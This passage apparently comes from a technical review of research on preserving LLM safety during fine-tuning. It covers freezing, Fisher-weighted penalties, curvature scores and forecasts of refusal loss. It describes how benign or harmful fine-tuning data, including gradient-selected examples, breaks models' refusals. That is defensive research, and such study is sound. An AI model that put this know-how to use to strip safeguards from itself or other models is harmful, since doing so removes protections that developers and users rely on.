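Other researchers have had more success with freezing. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that two methods from 2025 preserved safety, one by freezing whole neurons and the other by freezing a block of consecutive middle layers. The results are hard to compare because the studies froze different parts of the model and trained on different data.

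In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) varied the share of frozen weights in a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B. The attack success rate over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.4% with 30% and 18.4% with 50%. Freezing half of a model also limits what it can learn, so freezing a random half would be the natural comparison.

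Their own method rotates each weight matrix onto the main patterns in the layer's inputs on safety data, then freezes the 10% of rotated coefficients with the largest gradients. These patterns are the eigenvectors of A, one of the two K-FAC factors, so the method is roughly half of EK-FAC. In the same test, it lowered the rate to 14.7%, better than freezing half of the original weights. This fits the earlier point that a diagonal approximation can be much more accurate on better axes.

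The advantage is less clear in their ablation on Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Training on grade-school mathematics | Attack success rate | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important weights frozen, original axes | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Important coefficients frozen, rotated axes | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| Same, with each layer's outputs reordered | 8.4% | 40.0% |

The last row gives a rough idea of the noise. Reordering a layer's outputs and flipping some of their signs only relabels the coefficients, so it should produce the same model apart from rounding errors. The attack success rate still differed by 1.5 percentage points, compared with a gap of 2.3 points between the original and rotated axes. Freezing 1% of the rotated coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, so the rotation may help for a reason other than freezing. Kim and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that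 scales the step for each coefficient separately, so rotating the axes changes training even when nothing is frozen.

### Whether the weights form a stable set

A set of safety weights is more useful if the same set is found with different safety data. Li and colleagues tested this with ten datasets of harmful prompts and several scoring methods. They measured overlap as the number of weights found with all ten datasets divided by the number found with at least one. The table gives the range of overlap across models and cut-offs, before and after removing weights that also scored high on ordinary instructions.

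| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without general-purpose weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Wanda scores a weight by multiplying its size by the size of its inputs, without using gradients. The squared score is proportional to a pruning saliency for a different loss, the squared change in the layer's output. Wanda may select more stable sets of weights partly because a layer's inputs vary less between datasets than its gradients do.

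Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region that is independent of the dataset. This is a little harsh on SNIP, because overlap across ten sets is a demanding measure. If 80% of each set is a core shared by all ten, and the other 20% appears in no other set, the overlap is 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2) = 0.29, the value they found for the top 1% of SNIP scores in Llama 2 7B Chat. The same overlap could come from a shared core of only 31% of each set, if each remaining weight appears in nine of the ten sets. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost none in common.

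The choice of safety data matters, though. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, more similar datasets gave more similar SNIP and Wanda sets, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. SafeNeuron was tested on Llama 3 8B with ten datasets, nine of them from the same source. The overlap fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added came from that source, but by 23.7% when it was the one from a different source. Nine datasets from one source can therefore make a set look more stable than it is.

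Lists of important weights are more sensitive to sampling noise than the quadratic estimate is. If thousands of weights have nearly equal scores, a small change in the data moves many of them across the cut-off but barely changes the estimate, ½ΣFₖΔₖ².

A related dispute is whether safety has its own subspace, meaning a set of directions that can each combine many weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for one. As Li and colleagues summarize the results, the directions that alignment training changes amplify safe behavior and general ability equally, and no subspace clearly controls safety alone. This doesn't contradict the deletion experiment, because a few weights can be necessary for refusals while the directions that fine-tuning follows affect both refusals and general ability. But it suggests that any penalty strong enough to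 protect safety may also restrict learning.

### Deriving the penalty from the quadratic estimate

Freezing treats a weight as either essential or irrelevant. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues proposed a graded alternative, elastic weight consolidation, to stop networks from abruptly losing an old skill while learning a new one.

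The penalty follows from the quadratic estimate in two steps. A developer wants the lowest loss on a user's data while keeping the rise in safety loss under some limit. Replacing the safety loss with its quadratic estimate and giving the limit a multiplier λ turns this into minimizing

L_user(θ + Δ) + λ × ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The diagonal approximation then gives

L_user(θ + Δ) + (λ/2) Σ FₖΔₖ²

The penalty acts like a spring of stiffness λFₖ that pulls each weight toward its original value. If the user's loss for one weight is ½c(Δ − d)², training moves the weight by d without the penalty and by d × c/(c + λF) with it. For c = 1 and λ = 1, a weight with a safety curvature of F = 100 moves about 1% of d, and one with F = 1 moves half of d.

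The Laplace approximation gives the same penalty and also suggests a value for λ. After training on N safety examples, the approximate Gaussian over plausible weights has precision NF, if we ignore the prior. Using this Gaussian as the prior for training on M user examples adds (N/2)ΣFₖΔₖ² to their total loss, or N/(2M) × ΣFₖΔₖ² to their average loss, so λ = N/M. With 10,000 safety examples and 5,000 user examples, λ is 2. In practice, developers tune λ, so the method can still work if F has the wrong scale. If F is ten times too small, a λ ten times larger gives the same penalty.

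### Results on Llama 2

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared the penalty with other methods for preventing forgetting. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three harmless tasks. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, followed by the score on the new task, both in percent.

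| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment of film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Matching hidden states on user data | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Replaying safety examples | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

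On mathematics, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but the model still answered 44.8% of harmful prompts unsafely. On code, it lowered the attack success rate from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the coding score also fell by more than half. A model that hardly changes keeps its refusals whether or not the Fisher values are accurate, so the improvement on code is weak evidence that the curvature matrix identifies the right weights. The table also shows only one point on the trade-off for each task. A larger λ might have protected refusals better on mathematics, and a smaller one might have preserved more coding ability.

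A weak penalty is only one possible explanation for the failure on mathematics. The diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights, and fine-tuning may have moved the model too far for the original curvature to apply. If Alssum and colleagues used fixed refusals as targets, the model's confidence in them would have made the Fisher values very small, which would have weakened the penalty.

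Throughout training, the replay method compared the model's current outputs with its original outputs on a stored set of safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the user data (250 for mathematics). Elastic weight consolidation used safety data only to measure curvature before fine-tuning began, so even a perfect Fisher matrix would not have given it this ongoing check. Gradient projection also used the stored examples. Whenever an update would have raised the loss on them, to a first-order approximation, it removed the harmful part of the update. It has no curvature term, yet it did far better than elastic weight consolidation on mathematics and code. In this experiment, current gradients were more useful than curvature measured before training.

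Access to safety data can't be the whole explanation, because matching hidden states uses only the user's data and also kept the attack success rate low. That result needs some caution, because when Alssum and colleagues repeated the test with 10% harmful examples in the user data, five of the method's six figures were identical to those for clean data, which could be a copying error. With 20% harmful examples, the method's attack success rate on mathematics rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay.

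Replay may also look safer than it is when judged by attack success rate alone. In the test with 10% harmful data, the model trained on mathematics with replay refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while the plainly fine-tuned model refused 1.3%. Replay's low attack success rate may come partly from refusing more prompts in general.

### Fisher weights that measure something else

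Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) present AlignGuard-LoRA in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. The method finds the highest-curvature directions of an empirical Fisher matrix and penalizes the part of the LoRA update that lies along them. They report up to 50% less loss of alignment than with standard fine-tuning, and little or no loss of accuracy on the new task.

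However, Das and colleagues define that Fisher matrix with the gradients of the task loss, not a safety loss, so its high-curvature directions are the ones that matter most for the user's task. They support this choice with an experiment in which even small movements along these directions made the model refuse less. This is plausible, since general language ability probably relies on many of the same directions as refusals. But the penalty doesn't estimate safety loss, and it discourages movement where the task loss is most sensitive.

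The method has three other penalties, one to stabilize learning and two to keep safety and task updates apart. Das and colleagues report that each component contributes. But removing the Fisher penalty removes both the curvature weights and a general restraint on the size of the update, so a worse result doesn't show which of the two had helped.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, use the word "Fisher" for a different quantity again. They studied guard models, which check other models' inputs for harmful requests, and fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instructions. Their penalty keeps the guard's internal activations on safety prompts close to the original ones, along 32 directions per layer that help separate harmful from harmless prompts. The weight for direction u is

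average of (uᵀh)²

where h is the activation. This is the second moment of the activations, which measures how large they are along u. A Fisher value would measure how strongly the output depends on that direction. If every activation has a component of 10 along some direction that the later layers ignore, the second moment is 100 and the Fisher value is zero.

The penalty also squares these weights. A quadratic estimate multiplies the square of each parameter's change by its curvature, so curvatures of 9 and 1 should count in the ratio 9 to 1. Hossain and colleagues' formula puts the weights inside the square, so they count as 81 to 1. The penalty would therefore differ from the quadratic estimate even with true Fisher values.

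The test used only 20 harmful prompts. One guard model, Granite Guardian, refused 17 of them (85%) before fine-tuning, none after plain fine-tuning and 15 (75%) after fine-tuning with the penalty. After plain fine-tuning, the measured distance between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. This total collapse might reflect a faulty training run rather than a specific loss of safety. The keyword test for refusals is also poorly suited to guard models, since it counted 90% of the unmodified Llama Guard's outputs as ambiguous.

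On a larger set of prompts, another guard model, WildGuard, had an attack success rate of 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after plain fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty pulls activations toward the original model's, which can't by itself explain a better result than the original. Hossain and colleagues credit the curvature weights with sharpening the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. They promise ablations of each component but report none, so the improvement could equally come from including safety prompts throughout training.

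LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two small matrices, and a developer can multiply out that product and apply the usual elastic weight consolidation penalty to it. The paper's claim that the two methods are incompatible because LoRA freezes the original weights is therefore too strong.

### A tight limit on distance

An unweighted penalty, λ × ½ΣΔₖ², penalizes changes in every direction equally. In the experiment described earlier, Lu and colleagues used such a penalty while training on 500 harmful examples. Harmful answers became common even though the weights stayed at a distance of about 0.9 from the originals. Training on 500 harmless film reviews with no penalty moved the weights more than twice as far.

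Since the distance hardly changed, the direction must have changed. At a distance of 0.9, the quadratic estimate is 0.004 nats along a direction with curvature 0.01 and 4 nats along one with curvature 10. A limit on distance doesn't stop the optimizer from switching from the first direction to the second. Lu and colleagues mention elastic weight consolidation as one of the defenses that limit distance, but its Fisher weights are meant to penalize movement in high-curvature directions, and this experiment didn't include them.

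A second experiment in the same paper is more worrying for methods that protect a few chosen directions. Lu and colleagues restricted each layer's update to a random subspace by fixing one of LoRA's two factors at random and training only the other. In all eight random subspaces they tried, training on harmful examples produced a model that gave harmful answers more than 65% of the time. The eight updates were almost at right angles to one another, with cosines below 0.01.

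They conclude that harmful directions are everywhere, so a defense can't block them one by one. But updates at right angles to one another can each have a component along the same sensitive direction. If two updates each have a cosine of 0.05 with the same safety gradient, this adds only 0.0025 to the cosine between them. A full Fisher matrix might therefore give all eight updates a high predicted loss, even though a list of forbidden weights would miss most of them. Computing ½ΔᵀFΔ for each update would show whether it does.

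### Controls for a curvature penalty

Before researchers credit the curvature values with protecting refusals, they need to rule out that the penalty worked just by making the weights move less overall. Suppose a model has two weights with safety curvatures of 100 and 1, and the user's loss is ½(Δ₁ − 1)² + ½(Δ₂ − 1)², which starts at 1. The table compares four penalties, assuming the quadratic estimate of safety loss is exact.

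| Penalty | Moves | User's loss | Rise in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0 | 50.5 |
| Fisher-weighted, λ = 1 | 0.01, 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Unweighted, same average stiffness | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Unweighted, weaker | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.62 | 2.3 |
| Shuffled Fisher values | 0.5, 0.01 | 0.62 | 12.5 |

When the two penalties have the same average stiffness, the model loses less safety with the unweighted penalty than with the Fisher-weighted one, but only because it learns almost nothing. When the penalty strength is set to allow equal learning, the unweighted penalty leads to 18 times as much safety loss as the Fisher-weighted one. A fair comparison should therefore test several values of λ for each penalty and compare safety at the same score on the new task.

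Shuffling assigns the same Fisher values to the wrong weights. This tests whether it is enough to penalize changes to a few weights heavily and leave the rest nearly free, regardless of which weights are chosen. Researchers should shuffle the values within each weight matrix so that the total for each layer stays the same. If shuffled values protect refusals as well as the correct ones do, the penalty may still be useful, but its success is not evidence that the curvature estimates are accurate for individual weights.

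Alssum and colleagues' comparison includes neither control. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) did include an unweighted penalty, but on altered images of handwritten digits. Their paper is a replication of *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and has the same title. They found that elastic weight consolidation led to much less forgetting than training with no penalty, but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

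Every method must also use the same safety data in the same way. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects. They had about 300 examples of good behavior. Mixing these into the training data slightly reduced general alignment, while using them to penalize KL divergence from the original model gave one of the best trade-offs between alignment and the new task. They varied the strength of the methods and plotted the whole trade-off, which is much more informative than comparing the methods at a single setting.

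They did not test elastic weight consolidation, but their KL penalty is the quantity that ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates. Running both penalties on the same prompts would show how much protection the approximation loses. Researchers could also check the estimate directly, as studies of the Overlap Score do for finished models. Training with elastic weight consolidation already computes a diagonal quadratic estimate at every step, so they would only need to measure the actual KL divergence at a few checkpoints and plot it against the estimate.

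## Predicting which fine-tuning runs will damage safety

A developer choosing between fine-tuning runs needs a score that is high for runs that damage safety and low for those that don't. In February 2026, Springer and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether curvature can provide such a score.

### The Overlap Score

Their Overlap Score is ΔᵀFΔ, the quadratic estimate without the factor of ½. They compute it for each weight matrix from the randomly projected empirical Fisher described earlier, then average the scores within each transformer block.

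They tested the score on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, training each on seven datasets, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Three datasets were benign: dialogue summaries from SamSum, 100 random instructions from Alpaca, and 100 random grade-school math problems from GSM8K. A fourth, Pure Bad, contained 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other three had no openly harmful requests but were chosen to cause damage. Two consisted of bad advice, and the third, Alpaca Top 100, contained ordinary instructions whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples.

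Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each model's answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Before fine-tuning, Qwen averaged 1.24 and Llama 1.11.

| Dataset | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K Random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
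| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to Pure Bad's, and Springer and colleagues describe the benign datasets' scores as substantially lower. Alpaca Top 100 raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but its score didn't clearly separate it from the benign datasets.

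Fine-tuning on GSM8K brought Qwen to 3.42, much closer to the 3.78 from risky financial advice than to the 2.15 from SamSum. If GSM8K's predictive score on Qwen was as low as the description of the benign datasets implies, the score matched the dataset's benign label but failed to predict the damage.

Springer and colleagues don't report a correlation coefficient between the Overlap Score and harmfulness, only plots of each dataset's score by transformer block. Leaving out Alpaca Top 100, the score had to rank three datasets above three others, which a random ordering would do one time in 20. It did so for both models, but the two tests aren't independent because they used the same datasets. The paper also doesn't compare the score with the squared length of the weight change. The score grows with that length, so the bad-advice datasets may have scored higher only because they moved the weights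 further.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. This is a serious failure because harmfulness for Llama with LoRA ranged from 1.10 to 4.89, the widest range of the four settings, and large differences should be the easiest to detect. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions", new dominant directions in the weight matrices, that make the original Fisher matrix less reliable. But ΔᵀFΔ already accounts for the direction of Δ, however unusual, so their explanation works only if LoRA moved the weights beyond the region where the original curvature applies. The halfway check described earlier would show whether it did.

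Because the score needs the finished weight change, it is an audit and not a forecast.

### Drift into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues' theory does concern forecasts. It starts from the puzzle that benign fine-tuning damages safety far more than a random update would. A random update of length 1 has an expected safety loss of half the average curvature. If a model with 3 billion weights has 100 sensitive directions with a curvature of 100 each, and no curvature elsewhere, the expected loss is about 0.0000017 nats. The updates from benign fine-tuning must therefore line up with the sensitive directions somehow.

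Springer and colleagues propose that the updates drift into them, and they set out three conditions for this:

- Nearly all the safety curvature lies in a few directions.
- The first gradient of the fine-tuning loss is almost at right angles to those directions.
- As the weights move, the gradient turns towards them.

Let g be the first gradient of the fine-tuning loss and K the matrix of its second derivatives. If training takes very small steps for a time t, the weight change is

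Δ = −tg + ½t²Kg + terms in t³

The first term avoids the sensitive directions. The second doesn't have to, because Kg measures how the gradient changes along the path.

Suppose weight u has no effect on refusals, weight s has a safety curvature of 100, both start at zero, and the user's loss is −u + us. At the start, the slope is −1 along u and zero along s, so training only raises u. Once u is positive, the slope along s is also positive, and training lowers s. After a short time t, u is about t and s is about −½t². The safety loss is then

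½ × 100 × (½t²)² = 12.5t⁴

The loss is 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.02 nats at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, which is the fourth-power law that Springer and colleagues give as their main result.

An auditor doesn't need this theory, because the finished Δ already includes any drift. A forecaster who assumes the weights will move straight down the first gradient would predict no safety loss in this example.

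### The proof of the fourth-power law

The proof combines two lower bounds. The first puts the safety loss at no less than the quadratic estimate along the sensitive directions, minus a cubic allowance C|Δ|³ for the remainder. The second concerns the drift. If γ is the size of Kg along the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of their curvature, the quadratic estimate grows to at least about γ²t⁴/8. But the whole weight change grows like t, so the cubic allowance grows like t³:

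safety loss ≥ γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³

When t is below 8C/γ², the subtracted term is the larger one, so the right-hand side is negative and the bound is uninformative. Springer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ from the start of training.

A partial repair is possible because KL divergence can't be negative. Suppose the curvature along the first gradient g is exactly zero, meaning gᵀFg = 0. A nonzero cubic term would then make the divergence negative for a short step along either g or −g, so the cubic term must be zero. But the second condition allows a small overlap between the first gradient and the sensitive directions. With any overlap, the loss initially grows in proportion to t², and a fourth-power term can dominate only later.

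Even with zero overlap, other fourth-order terms can cancel the drift. If refusals in the example above depend on s + ½u² instead of s alone, the curvature at the starting weights is unchanged, because ½u² has no slope at zero, so all three conditions still hold. But training moves the weights to about u = t and s = −½t², where s + ½u² is close to zero. The model refuses almost exactly as before, and the safety loss grows only as t⁸.

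In an appendix, Springer and colleagues limit how fast the sensitive directions may rotate, which would exclude this example. They still subtract a term in t³ in the proof there and reach the same conclusion, so the gap remains. A corrected theorem that assumes exactly zero overlap and slow rotation looks possible, but they haven't proved one.

The law as stated also includes the curvature twice. It gives a lower bound on the loss of λγ²t⁴, up to a constant, where λ is the lowest curvature among the sensitive directions, but γ already contains the square root of the curvature. In the first example, λ is 100 and γ is 10, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct loss of 12.5t⁴. Multiplying by λ makes it 100 times too large. The last line of the proof has γ²t⁴ without the extra λ.

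### Testing the law

In their experiments, Springer and colleagues check that a few directions hold most of the curvature and compute the Overlap Score for finished models, but they don't measure the fourth-power law. They say that calculating the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss would take too much computation.

Calculating the full matrix K takes too much compute, but the theory uses only the product Kg. A developer can approximate Kg by computing the fine-tuning gradient at the original weights and again after a tiny step along g, then dividing the difference by the step length and multiplying by the length of g. Averaging the squared dot product of Kg with each safety gradient then gives γ², as long as the sensitive directions account for nearly all the curvature. This takes little more compute than the Fisher gradients, so researchers could check whether γ predicts which datasets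 do the most damage.

They could also test the law directly by measuring the KL divergence on harmful prompts at early checkpoints and plotting it against training time on logarithmic axes. A slope of 2 would mean that the updates overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, and a slope of 4 would support the drift theory.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* provides the closest measurement. It tracked Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 ordinary instructions and measured how far the weights moved along a "danger direction", the weight change produced by training on harmful examples. Early in training, this movement grew quickly from 0 to 6, while a reward model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the safety score dropped below 1.

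The late collapse fits a fourth-power law, but it also fits a quadratic rise or a threshold at which the most likely answer changes. The fast early movement fits the drift theory less well, since drift should start slowly and speed up. That mismatch isn't decisive, because the danger direction may differ from the high-curvature directions, and because the experiment used AdamW, which rescales each step, while the theory assumes plain gradient descent. The pattern also didn't hold for Llama 3.1 trained on Alpaca, which lost safety at a more even rate.

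### Curvature before and after benign fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured safety curvature in the original chat model, after extra safety training, and after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. The safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues of their empirical Fisher about a hundredfold. If the true curvature fell that much, the same weight change should cause about a hundredth of the safety loss. The table gives attack success rates after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

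| Model | No extra safety training | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |

Extra safety training protected Llama a little in one case and otherwise made the result slightly worse. The weight changes differed across models, but a weight change would have to be ten times as long to offset a hundredfold drop in curvature. Either the empirical Fisher greatly exaggerates the drop, or fine-tuning moved the models too far for the curvature at the start to matter. Both explanations are plausible because the loss looks flat around confident refusals.

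After benign fine-tuning, safety curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose in the last few. The largest eigenvalue for the last layer's down-projection, the MLP's output matrix, rose 11.2-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold on science questions, which served as a control. Guo and colleagues interpret this as damage to "routing", meaning that the model still recognizes harmful requests but fine-tuning disrupts the late computation that turns recognition into refusal.

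A loss of confidence could produce much of the same rise. In the two-answer model, the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. An 11.2-fold rise therefore requires 1 − p to rise only 3.3-fold, for example from 10% to 33%. Guo and colleagues also took their 100 prompts from the larger safety training set, so the safety-trained model may have nearly memorized those refusals, which would make the curvature before fine-tuning very small.

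The science control doesn't rule this out. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller change than the loss of refusals, so a confidence effect would also be smaller there.

A change in confidence can't easily explain why the layers differ, though. In the two-answer model, a fall in p multiplies the curvature of every layer by the same factor, but Guo and colleagues found that curvature fell in the middle layers and rose in the late ones. So something specific to the late layers probably changed. Repeating the measurement with answers sampled from each model would show how much of the rise remains.

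They also tried to locate the damage by copying activations between models. Copying the final layer's activation at the first answer token from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in how strongly the models favored refusal words over compliance words. But only a normalization step and the output matrix come after that point, so the copy would restore nearly all the difference even if the damage had happened much earlier in the network.

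The best evidence for the routing account is how easily the models recovered, which doesn't involve curvature. Forcing the Llama model trained on 256 safety examples to begin its answers with "I'm sorry" lowered its attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. For the model trained on 10,000, the rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate down to zero. A model that could no longer recognize harmful requests probably wouldn't recover so quickly.

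The 11.2-fold rise also can't serve as a forecast, because Guo and colleagues measured it after the damage was done.

### The size of the update

The simplest alternative to a curvature score is how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA, which restricts the update, did much less damage than full fine-tuning at first. For Llama with 10,000 safety examples, the attack success rate after 100 benign examples was 11.0% with LoRA and 59.6% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 31.2% and 67.6%. They attribute this to LoRA limiting movement in sensitive directions, but they report neither the distance nor the curvature for these runs.

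One fine-tuning run can change a model more than another and still lead to fewer harmful answers. For Llama with 256 safety examples, full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples instead of 100 lowered MMLU from 52.5% to 30.6%, so it clearly changed the model more. But the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 74.8%.

A theoretical result explains how even a tiny update can have large side effects. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, studies how much fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and fine-tuning raises its output by 1 on the input (0.6, 0.8). The smallest weight change that does this is (0.6, 0.8), which also raises the output on an unrelated test input, (1, 0), by 0.6. If every input is ten times larger, the weights need to change only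 a tenth as much, but the test output still rises by 0.6.

Awasthi and colleagues call the relevant quantity tangent-space overlap. They consider the directions in which the fine-tuning examples can push the weights and find the one that changes the test outputs least. For their squared loss, this is the direction with the lowest curvature, measured with a Gauss-Newton matrix computed on the test inputs. The overlap depends only on the original model and the data, so it can be used to predict side effects before fine-tuning. In their experiments with linear and simple nonlinear models, the side effects tracked this overlap, not the distance between inputs or how far the weights moved.

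The guarantee is weak for a language model because it uses the least sensitive direction. A fine-tuning set of 100 answers with 100 tokens each has 10,000 token positions, and every position can push the weights in many directions. At least one of these directions is likely to have almost no effect on refusals, which makes the guaranteed minimum close to zero. The theory also assumes small weight changes, and it counts an improvement in safety as a side effect, as KL divergence does.

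### Gradient similarity

A forecaster can also check whether training examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful examples do. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), He and colleagues used this method in 2024 to choose 100 benign examples, and fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or math questions.

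Alpaca Top 100 was selected this way using Llama-2-7B-Chat, so it allows a small, direct comparison between gradient similarity and the Overlap Score. Gradient similarity, computed on a different model before any of these runs, correctly identified the dataset as dangerous for both models under full fine-tuning. The Overlap Score did not, even though it was computed from the finished weights. Neither method did well for Llama with LoRA, where the dataset did almost no harm.

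Guo and colleagues found a weaker effect. They fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety and compared the results with those from random examples. When they chose the examples by He and colleagues' ranking, the attack success rate was 9 to 29 percentage points lower than with random examples but still above 52%. With a second ranking method, the examples ranked safest did more damage than random ones in one of three cases.

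The difference from the 2024 result may come from how strong the training was. Random examples raised the attack success rate to only 13% in He and colleagues' experiment, but to 63–83% in Guo and colleagues'. When almost any data breaks a model's refusals, the choice of examples matters less.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* compared its first-order score with five rivals, including He and colleagues' gradient method. For each training example, the score measures whether a single update points more towards a model trained on harmful data than towards one trained for safety. The score put five groups of examples in the right order of risk in 10 of 12 settings, while the rivals did so in 2 of 30. In one setting, the group that gradient similarity ranked as riskiest led to an attack success rate of 3.5%, compared with 15.6% for the group it ranked as safest.

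Much of the advantage came from scaling each weight matrix's update to the same length. Without this step, examples with short answers tended to score too high, and the gap between the riskiest and safest groups fell from 69 percentage points to 13. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also gave the right order for Qwen3-32B.

Testing groups across the whole ranking is more informative than testing only the extremes, because a score can separate the extremes and still rank everything in between badly. *DataShield* (2026) scores examples by how far they shift a model's activations towards compliance, then fine-tunes on the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, simply rating the training text with a reward model separated the extremes by an average of 44 points, close to the 50 points for the paper's own method, but rarely ranked the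 middle groups correctly.

These experiments keep dataset size and training settings fixed. A score that leaves out the length of each update may rank datasets well under those conditions, but a developer can't use it to judge whether doubling the learning rate is dangerous.

### Activations and training loss

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict its behavior afterwards. They used LoRA to fine-tune 32-billion-weight models on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice or insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. For each test question, they measured the squared size of the original model's activations along 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear model to predict the fine-tuned model's score on each question from these measurements.

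In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues report an R² of 0.22 to 0.52 for a linear model that predicts a fine-tuned model's score on each question from the original model's activations. Its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points smaller, on a 0 to 100 scale, than the error from predicting the average score for every question. This shows that some questions are more vulnerable than others, and that the activations partly predict which. But the linear model doesn't predict which fine-tuning runs will do damage. It is fitted to the same fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it needs test results from the run it is supposed to predict. It also has no information about the training data.

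In the same study, training loss is a simpler predictor that does compare runs. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. Runs with lower training loss generally gave more harmful answers, and the correlation between training loss and harmlessness on 320 harmful questions was 0.75. Developers already record training loss, so a curvature score should at least predict harm better than training loss does on harmful data. There is less reason to expect the same relation with benign data, because learning the task well doesn't mean learning to give bad advice.

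### What a fair test needs

For a finished model, a curvature score should be compared with a short refusal test. Running 100 harmful prompts measures the attack success rate to within about 10 percentage points, and the Overlap Score itself requires gradients on 100 answers.

The most important control is to replace the Fisher matrix with the identity matrix, which makes the score the squared length of the update. If some of Batra and colleagues' 30 tasks moved the weights much further than others, squared length alone might also have an R² close to their 0.991. They report an R² of 0.887 between the diagonal approximation and the full Fisher matrix, but a comparison with a score that ignores curvature would be more informative.

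A forecast should also beat predictions based on gradient similarity, the dataset's label, and the average damage in the same model's other runs. The comparison with other runs matters because models differ so much. In Springer and colleagues' experiment, even dialogue summaries raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 2.15 under full fine-tuning. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) accounts for these differences by fine-tuning each model on neutral data first. Before training, the forecaster must give the probability that a run will make the model choose misaligned answers more often on 200 multiple-choice questions. A run counts as misaligned only if, among other conditions, the shift exceeds the model's usual drift on neutral data. The threshold wrongly flags no more than 5% of held-out neutral runs.

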